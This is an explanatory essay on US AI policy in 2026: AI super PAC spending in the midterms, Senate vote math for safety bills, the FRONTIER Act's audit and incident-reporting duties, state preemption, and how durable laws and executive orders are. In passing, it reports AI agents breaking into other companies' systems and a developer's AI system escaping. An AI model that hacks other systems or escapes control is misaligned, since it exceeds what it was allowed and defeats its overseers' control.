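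The attack seemed to help Bores at first. He had been far from the front of a crowded field, and becoming the first target of a $100 million network raised his profile (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). In the June primary he finished second to another assemblymember, Micah Lasher, who led 39.1% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to HR NEWS.

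Leading the Future's contribution to this defeat is hard to determine. The AI networks spent nearly twice as much for Bores as against him, although *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) says that Big Tech's money "buried" him. The governor and the retiring incumbent also supported Lasher, and a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. The margin was only about four points, so the attack ads or any of several other factors could have decided the race.

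The result was an ambiguous warning to other politicians because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his June race for the state Senate while openly criticizing AI super PAC money. Leading the Future also lost donor support over the New York fight. Brockman withdrew his second gift after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

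AP had reported a smaller clash between the two sides in Illinois in March, although Fortune (2026) described the New York primary as the only race so far in which they had fought each other. In Illinois, Think Big spent more than $1 million to support Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman, and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against him. He lost. AP adds that both committees opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy regulation of technology, so Public First did not always support the candidate with the strictest position.

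### Winning safe seats and losing close ones

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats in November to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate by 56 to 44. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. Two winners backed by Public First, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had been architects of major state AI laws.

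Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time. Fairshake had the same rate in 2024, winning 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times. Fairshake's record is more impressive because a group can reach a high win rate by backing favorites, and Fairshake's winners included three in Senate battlegrounds and nine in House battlegrounds. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, where one party nearly always wins, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

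In the general election, the network spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that contested general-election races had received only 5% of the two networks' direct spending. The published figures support this estimate. By October 26, the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on general elections. Leading the Future accounted for $7.4 million of the general-election spending, and HR NEWS's summary of the analysis reports that 31% of that, or about $2.3 million, went to competitive races. This is 4% of the two networks' combined spending on primaries and general elections. The share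 would be just under 6% if all of Public First's $1.1 million in general-election spending were also counted.

The share rose slightly in the last week. Graham's $4.8 million and the roughly $1.1 million for two Republicans who lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina make up between 7% and 8% of the $79 million in White's tracker. Direct spending also excludes much of the industry's activity in battleground states. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, had about $50 million and planned a campaign defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks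 disclosure rules.

Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks avoided close races because they realized how unpopular AI had become. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that the primary effectively decides who wins a safe seat, and fewer people vote in it, so the same advertising has more influence. Leading the Future preferred primaries for building candidates' name recognition and shaping their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* shows that it was already backing primary candidates in reliably Republican districts in April, two months before the Bores result. But it still had more than $20 million after the election, which suggests that it was also being cautious.

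Candidates who are safe bets to win also do not always support the positions of the groups that back them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

### How much of the result was about AI

A national swing against Republicans explains many of the losses. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters in 2026 were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The Republican-aligned Senate Leadership Fund spent more than $558 million but lost all five of its top races. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown a second time, but he won. In the closest races, most Republicans with AI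 money lost regardless of which network had backed them, so their party probably mattered more than their position on AI.

NBC's exit poll, which offers more direct evidence about AI, found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, and that those voters favored Democrats by 65% to 33%. Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

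The 32-point margin is less striking when compared with the overall vote. Democrats won women by 19 points and men by 2, according to KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026). If women cast slightly more than half the votes, the national margin was about 11 points. Voters who cared about AI were then roughly 21 points more Democratic than the electorate, and the remaining 44% favored Republicans by about 16 points. These estimates are approximate because they combine two polls.

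That 21-point difference does not show that AI changed anyone's vote. Democratic voters had heard their candidates attack the technology industry all year, and many who would have voted Democratic anyway could truthfully call AI a major factor. The question also let people name AI without ranking it against other issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) describes a survey in which most voters said inflation had caused them at least moderate hardship over the past year.

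### Data centers and safety rules

The NBC question combined data centers with AI, although the two raise different concerns. Opposition to data centers is easier to see in the election results. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict them, including an outright ban in Ohio. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed having one built in their community, as did 52% of Republicans, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, the answer closest to a concern about safety.

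The same survey provides some evidence that the issue helped Democrats. Opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But a survey taken at one time cannot show which opinion came first, and Republicans also campaigned on the issue. MPR News (2026) reported that from January to August, groups and candidates spent over $22 million on ads about data centers supporting Republicans and over $21 million on those supporting Democrats. Both parties made largely the same argument about tax breaks and electricity bills. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

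People who think AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose data centers, and two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll expected AI to harm society more than help it. But candidates who promised to limit data centers made a commitment about electricity, water and land, which they can keep in office without voting to require safety tests or incident reports.

The elections weakened the threat that Leading the Future was expected to pose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters on AI more than they fear pro-AI spending. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The network's allies can therefore help block a strict safety law, but the national rulebook it wants would also need 60 votes.

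## Why federal AI safety bills stall

A bill can have majority support in Congress and still fail. The standard explanation, from the political scientist Keith Krehbiel's 1998 book *Pivotal Politics*, focuses on the members whose votes a bill cannot pass without. These members are usually some distance from the political center of the chamber, because ending debate in the Senate or overriding a president's veto takes more than a simple majority.

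### Counting the votes for 2027

If the 100 senators were ranked from the one who wants the strictest federal AI rules to the one who wants the weakest, a bill to tighten the rules would gain votes from the strict end first. The bill has to satisfy the 60th senator, and not only the 51st who would complete a simple majority, because opponents can filibuster. This means they block a vote by continuing debate, and a motion to stop them, called cloture, takes 60 votes. If the president vetoes the bill, it also has to satisfy the 67th senator and the 290th member of the House, ranked the same way, to reach the two-thirds majorities needed for an override.

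Krehbiel calls these members pivots. They compare a bill with current law, and may reject a bill close to their own views if current law is closer. A bill to loosen the rules gains votes from the other end of the line, so its 60th vote comes from the 41st senator. When the president prefers weak rules, any existing policy between the preferences of the 41st and 67th senators cannot be changed, because a stricter bill would lose the 67th senator's vote and a looser one would lose the 41st's. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval.

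The table applies this to the Congress that meets on January 3, 2027, on the assumption that every Democrat supports a safety bill and every member votes. Some House figures are approximate because the tally by Lau and colleagues leaves out three seats.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
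| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | 28 to 31 |

A safety bill that Trump would sign needs votes from four Republican senators. Overriding a veto would take 11, plus about 30 House Republicans. Both counts are minimums because Democrats are divided on AI, and supporters must find another Republican for each Democrat who votes no.

Senate Democrats could abolish the filibuster for legislation by majority vote, as earlier majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. That would do little for AI safety while Trump is president, because he could still veto bills and the Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. It would help only if Trump wanted to sign a bill that at least 41 of the 44 Republican senators wanted to block, which is unlikely.

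The election also made it harder to pass a law that only blocks state AI rules. Republicans began the outgoing Congress with 53 senators, so they needed seven Democrats to end debate. In January they will need 16 Democrats to end debate in the Senate and more than 40 to pass a bill in the House.

Large bipartisan majorities can still form on subjects related to AI safety. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from costs that data centers create, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill still faced amendments and a final vote. Voters see this part of AI policy on their electricity bills, and both parties had campaigned on it.

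Frontier safety bills are also difficult because developers still face state laws in California, New York and Illinois if Congress does nothing. A Republican who dislikes regulation may therefore prefer a federal law to leaving those states in charge, while a Democrat who wants regulation may prefer the state laws to a weak federal one. Krehbiel's model places everyone on a single scale, but these bills involve at least two questions: how strict the federal duties should be, and how much the states may add. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan tried to trade concessions on one question for concessions on the other.

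### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, the two released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its main trade-off. Companies that train the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following those plans. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI systems but could still regulate how people and businesses use them.

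The draft would have displaced more than the three state laws on frontier developers. Saxena reports that Trahan's office also named a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarks for AI-generated content.

Some of the draft had little to do with catastrophic risk and could attract votes for other reasons. The draft absorbed several bipartisan bills, including ones on whistleblowers, workforce training and data center energy efficiency, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), it would also have doubled the fines for certain frauds committed with AI and renewed a 2015 law that legally protects companies that share information about cyber threats.

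Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, DLA Piper reports. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors, who had asked for comments, made substantial changes before introducing the safety provisions as a separate bill.

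### What the FRONTIER Act would require

That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed on July 23. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in a higher tier also have all the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
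| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; regularly summarize the risks of models used inside the company |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

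Because the large tier depends mostly on spending, it could include a well-funded company that does not yet sell much.

The annual audit checks whether the company followed its own safety plan, while the verifier judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The bill defines "good enough" as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A verifier who expected enormous benefits from a model could therefore approve it despite a considerable risk.

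The federal bill would give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include "loss of control" of a model, which the bill does not define. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the federal wording is more likely to cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was hurt.

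The public might learn little from the reports companies would file under the FRONTIER Act, because the reports would be confidential. Yet in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin says incidents like the escape of a developer's AI system "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." From 2028, the Commerce Department would send Congress and the president an annual summary containing only anonymized, combined information. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports themselves.

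Violations would cost up to $1 million each, and each day would count as a new violation. The US attorney general and the state attorneys general who had signed up could sue. However, a federal suit would prevent states from suing the same company over the same violations, and would pause any state suit already under way. An administration that favored lenient enforcement could therefore keep the states out by filing a modest case of its own.

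The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds by any other means. But the president could still dismiss the secretary, who alone would hold the emergency power.

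A new under secretary of commerce would run most of the program. This official could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing.

### What the states would give up

In exchange for these duties, the July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors, apply their general laws to AI companies and set conditions for their own purchases. The ban is narrower than the one in the June draft, and California's training-data law would probably survive it.

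The clause appears to cover existing laws as well as new ones. It bans enforcement, and Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. But a court could read the word "new" as protecting existing laws.

Trahan and the other Democratic sponsors accepted this when Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democrats, called the bill imperfect but argued that Congress needed one that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law."

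The election gave Trahan a different majority. Her November 19 outline would replace the bill's limits on state law with a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

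Trahan will not need Obernolte's vote in the new House, but she will still need four Republican senators and Trump's signature. A federal floor that allows stricter state laws would remove much of what the July bill offered them, because companies would not get a single set of rules. It also hardly fits the "minimally burdensome national standard" that the White House asked for in March.

Courts might also have trouble applying a federal floor. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. Suppose a state required reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injured someone, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but covered every loss of control. The state law would be stricter about timing but looser about coverage. Congress would need to say whether courts should compare whole laws or individual requirements.

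At a December panel, Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. Courts would then displace a state rule only where it directly conflicted with the federal one, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued for consistent national requirements because differing state rules and definitions are especially costly for small businesses. The two positions are compatible if the national standard is strong, but a strong standard is the hardest part to get through the Senate, where it needs 60 votes.

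### The three-year sunset clause

The June draft's sunset clause covered its transparency and audit requirements as well as its broad limits on state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no expiration date for either.

Broadband Breakfast saw the three-year limit as a way to make the trade of federal duties for limits on state rules politically workable. Congress had already rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and opponents could more easily accept a shorter one. An end date also makes sense when nobody knows how well licensed auditors will perform, because it makes Congress look at the results. The federal duties and the limits on states would end together, so both sides would have a reason to negotiate a renewal. Without one, companies would face state rules again and safety advocates would lose the federal audits.

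Opponents thought three years was too long to restrict the states. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own transparency bill the White House had opposed, told the December panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI." Keith's account attributes the three-year clause to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft. In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They warned that the industry would use the freeze to challenge state measures in court. The line between building and using AI makes such challenges possible, since a state rule about the use of a chatbot may require changes to the model behind it.

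A sunset clause also weakens the federal duties themselves. Opponents of audits need 60 Senate votes to repeal them under a permanent law, but under a sunset clause, supporters need 60 votes to keep them. The audits can then lapse if 41 senators block the renewal or the president vetoes it. If Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, it would have expired in December 2029, in the first year of the next president's term.

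A sunset clause would end the limits on state law as easily as the federal duties, so it appeals more to people who think the state laws are better than the federal one. Expiration would let the states take over again if the federal audits turned out to be weak, but it would also put audits that worked well at risk. Congress could instead make the federal duties permanent and let only the limits on states expire. Safety advocates would gain the most from this, and companies would probably demand weaker duties in return.

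### Committees and the fight over who handles AI

Most bills never reach a Senate vote to end debate. In the House, each subject belongs to a standing committee, which can usually stop a bill by not taking it up. The Speaker, who leads the majority party, largely decides which of the surviving bills get a vote.

Saxena reports that the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its sponsors had filed it as one bill. They split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The Science Committee approved those in its area over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. That month 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

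The FRONTIER Act still has to satisfy more than one committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where both sponsors sit, and to the Science Committee. If it became law, House Energy and Commerce, Senate Commerce, and the Judiciary Committees of both chambers would receive notice of emergency orders.

A single committee for AI might solve this problem. Either chamber can create a select committee, usually temporary, to deal with one subject. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. After the election, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of the two chambers, but on December 1 he lost the Democratic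 leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

Leaders of existing committees have a selfish reason to resist a new AI committee, since control over AI bills gives them influence over a large industry. They can also fairly object that a new committee may only add another step. When House Democrats created a select committee on climate change in 2007, the chair of Energy and Commerce objected, and the new committee got no power to write legislation. Energy and Commerce later produced the main climate bill, which passed the House in 2009 but never got a vote in the Senate. A select committee on AI with the same limits could investigate companies and build expertise, but it could not send the FRONTIER Act to the floor.

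House members have also organized outside the committees. In November a cross-party group started the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, who wrote the incident-reporting bill with the seven-day deadline. They plan to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. As an informal group, the caucus cannot issue subpoenas or approve bills, but it can introduce members of different committees and find the Republican co-sponsors a safety bill will need.

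### Attaching AI provisions to bills that must pass

Sponsors can avoid many of these obstacles by adding their proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. It is sure to get floor time, and members rarely vote against the whole bill because they dislike one provision. Its provisions can also remain in force long after the year it covers.

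Presidents also find the annual defense bill hard to block. In December 2020 Trump vetoed it, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet platforms from lawsuits. Both chambers overrode him within ten days, the only override of his first term. An AI provision in such a bill could get the 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto, even if some of those senators would not support it as a separate bill.

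In November 2026, lawmakers from both parties were trying to use the next defense bill to limit AI chip exports, after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia drew attention to its sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that the lawmakers circulated language from four existing bills, one of which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Johnson and Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions.

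Without that kind of agreement, negotiators tend to drop a provision that could endanger the larger bill. Both attempts in 2025 to attach a ban on state AI laws failed. Limits on chip exports fit in a defense bill because they are closely tied to national security, and they don't require Congress to decide what states may regulate. Adding the FRONTIER Act would raise that dispute. A short incident-reporting requirement that is presented as a cyber defense measure and doesn't address state law would have a better chance of being included.

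## What happens when party control changes

If Congress passes an AI safety law in 2027, a new president and a new Congress could start rewriting it in early 2029. Political scientists have measured how often this happens to other policies. Many use survival analysis, a method common in medicine, to estimate the chance that a policy will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. They pay particular attention to divided government, in which the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress, as will be the case from January 2027.

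### How long programs, laws and orders last

A federal domestic program has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said in an interview with the Niskanen Center. Over the decade, that comes to between 34% and 40%. Patashnik was citing a 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell of spending on every federal domestic program that began between 1971 and 2003. Americans often say that government programs never end, and Patashnik said people believe this because they look at survivors such as Social Security and overlook the programs that died.

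Berry and colleagues found that changes in the party makeup of Congress strongly affected which programs ended or shrank. A program that begins under divided government usually has sponsors in both parties. By this logic, it should be more likely to last, because no single election removes all its supporters.

Research on major laws suggests the opposite. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that later Congresses were more likely to amend laws written by diverse coalitions than laws written by strong, unified ones. The report on their follow-up project, available in the grants database Grantome, also finds that Congress amends laws sooner if they were passed under divided government. A united majority can write the law it wants and protect it against later changes, while a divided government has to compromise, so each side may want to change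 the law later. But a law that Congress amends early has not necessarily failed, since amendments can strengthen laws as well as weaken them.

Passage by a single party does not protect every part of a law either. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act alone, and it is still in force, but Congress and the courts have repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions (Scheffler 2024). Congress repealed a public insurance program for long-term care in 2013 and a tax on expensive health plans in 2019, before either had taken effect. Scheffler attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs," in which choices that help a bill pass make the law easier to cut back. The three-year sunset clause in the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have been such a choice.

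*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017), the main study on revoking executive orders, used survival analysis on revocations between 1937 and 2013 to examine the effects of an order's own features and the political climate it faced later. According to *Between Two Fires*, a later paper on the same subject, presidents were less likely to revoke orders that dated from a time of conflict between the president and Congress, rested on a statute, or dealt with foreign policy. Divided government thus seems to shorten the life of laws but lengthen that of orders. A likely reason orders last longer is that a president who faces a hostile Congress writes them more cautiously, which gives a successor less to object to.

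*Between Two Fires* also measures what makes presidents more likely to revoke old orders, using 2,951 orders from 1955 to 2013. Presidents revoked 33% of these orders and substantially amended 11%. The odds of revocation in a given year were 86% lower when the other party controlled Congress than when the president's party did. They were 83% lower when 46% of the public disapproved of the president than when 28% did. Old orders are therefore most at risk from a popular new president whose party controls Congress. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders and Trump revoked 11 of Barack Obama's.

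The evidence on divided government is fragile. *Executive Action That Lasts* reran Thrower's analysis and found that 65 revocations in her data were attributed to the wrong president. After these errors were corrected, the estimated effect of divided government was positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero, depending on which other factors the model included. Disagreement between the president who signed an order and the one who inherited it had the most consistent effect. In addition, one order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for 23% of the revocations in the original data, and most of the orders it canceled were obsolete.

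The paper's own estimates, which run to 2020, are more modest. The average order had an 11% chance of revocation during the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and 3 points higher if the order was issued under unified government. It was nearly 7 points lower for orders that directly moved or assigned government land, property or staff.

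### A simple survival model

The risk of repeal accumulates over several elections. Let p be the chance that control of the government changes at an election, and q the chance that the new government then repeals the rule. The rule's chance of surviving one election is 1 − pq, and its chance of surviving n elections is (1 − pq)ⁿ.

The values in the table are illustrative, though the last row's q of 0.15 approximates the revocation rates in *Executive Action That Lasts*. The statute has a lower p because its opponents usually need the presidency, a House majority and 60 Senate votes to repeal it.

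| Illustrative case | p | q | Chance of surviving one election | Chance of surviving two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order that the other party has attacked | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Federal statute | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Average executive order | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The average executive order is almost as likely to survive as a statute, because most successors have no reason to revoke it. An order is in danger when the party taking power has promised to repeal it, since an order is easier to undo than a statute. Polarization therefore matters more for orders than for statutes.

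The formula counts only outright repeal after a change of party control, so it misses budget cuts, weak enforcement and retreats by the party that made the rule. Colorado's Democrats passed the state's AI act in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, and they held the legislature and the governor's office both times, so the formula would have put the chance of that replacement at zero.

It also assumes that every rule in a group faces the same risk at every election. Suppose half of a set of rules have a q of 0.8 and half have a q of 0.1, with p at 0.5. At the first election, 22.5% of the rules disappear. At the second, only 18.5% of the survivors do, because more of the vulnerable rules have already gone. The rate of loss falls even though no individual rule has become safer. Patashnik's observation that programs are most vulnerable in their first decade could partly reflect this sorting. Programs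 may also gain defenders as they age, which would lower q.

### What happened to Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on October 30, 2023. Republicans held the House at the time, and Thrower associates divided government with longer-lasting orders, but this one lasted less than 15 months. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal it, so q was close to 1 once Trump won the election.

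Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as part of a wider reversal of Biden's agenda. Executive Order 14148 canceled it along with dozens of Biden's other orders and directives. Trump canceled more that March, many of them on climate change and clean energy, as Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* describes.

Revoking the order did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under it. On January 23, Trump signed another order requiring officials to review that work and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy. The results differed across the main parts of that work.

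| Outcome | Part of the order | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ended | Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and safety testing of their most powerful models | Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports regular, but never finished it |
| Ended | A White House council coordinated AI policy across agencies | It lost its mandate when Trump revoked the order |
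| Continued under another name | Agencies had to manage the risks of their own AI use | In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced its 2024 memo but kept chief AI officers, public lists of AI uses and extra checks on "high-impact" ones |
| Continued under another name | The government developed tests for advanced models | The AI Safety Institute, which did much of this work, became CAISI |
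| Already completed | The National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write guidance on generative AI | It published the guidance in July 2024 |
| Already completed | The Commerce Department had to study models whose weights anyone can download | It reported in July 2024 and recommended monitoring the risks without restricting the models |

The main duty on private companies ended, while several provisions that organized the government's own work survived. *Executive Action That Lasts* offers a partial explanation. A president can stop future reports from companies by signing an order, but cannot take published guidance back from the people who have read it. The chief AI officers survived because Trump wanted agencies to use more AI and needed someone in each agency to manage that.

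Part of the order also survived in state law. Biden's reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and California and New York later used the same threshold in their laws on frontier developers. Trump could revoke the federal duty but not the state laws. An order that is likely to be short-lived can still have a lasting effect if it gives legislators elsewhere a definition to adopt.

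### From the 2023 pledges to the 2026 accord

Three months before his order, Biden had announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have employees and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, including the point at which they would consider a risk intolerable.

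The companies intended their 2023 pledges to last until regulations covered the same issues. Trump could not revoke the pledges as he did Biden's order, so they formally remained in effect. But no agency had a legal duty to check whether the companies kept them, and the officials who had negotiated them left office with Biden.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four steps:

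1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It watches especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
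4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The last two steps go further than the 2023 pledges, which called for outside testing of models but not for an auditor of the company's controls or a board committee. The accord is narrower in other respects, since the auditors report to the board and none of the four steps includes a promise to share information with the government or the public. Business Standard notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore follow all four steps and still test for different dangers.

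The list of signatories also changed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia had all made the 2023 pledges, while xAI was a new signatory. Microsoft and Amazon had been among the first seven companies to make the pledges in 2023. Neither signed this time, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

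The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The accord might still create some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead consumers about their own practices. Most of the text describes what companies should do, but near the end the signers declare that their companies "are committed to doing this" (text reproduced in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026), and a regulator bringing a case would probably start with that statement.

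A future president could ignore the accord without revoking anything. The accord is most likely to last if it becomes law, and the signers acknowledge that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The FRONTIER Act would do this for large developers by requiring annual audits. If the companies have already hired auditors before Congress votes, a legal requirement will cost them less, and they may resist it less.

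### Who would defend a safety rule

Political scientists call this kind of effect policy feedback. A rule in force changes the politics around it by creating groups that defend it or organize against it. Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* uses policy feedback to explain why some reforms lasted after Congress passed them and others did not.

Airline deregulation is an example of a reform that lasted. After Congress let airlines choose their own fares and routes in 1978, they rebuilt their networks around hub airports, and new low-cost carriers entered the market. Congress also abolished the agency that had controlled fares. Within a few years, returning to the old system would have meant undoing investments across the industry. The 1986 tax reform was less durable. It removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but Congress could still grant new ones. Companies had good reason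 to lobby for tax breaks, and hardly anyone had a stake in keeping the tax code simple, so Congress gradually restored many of them.

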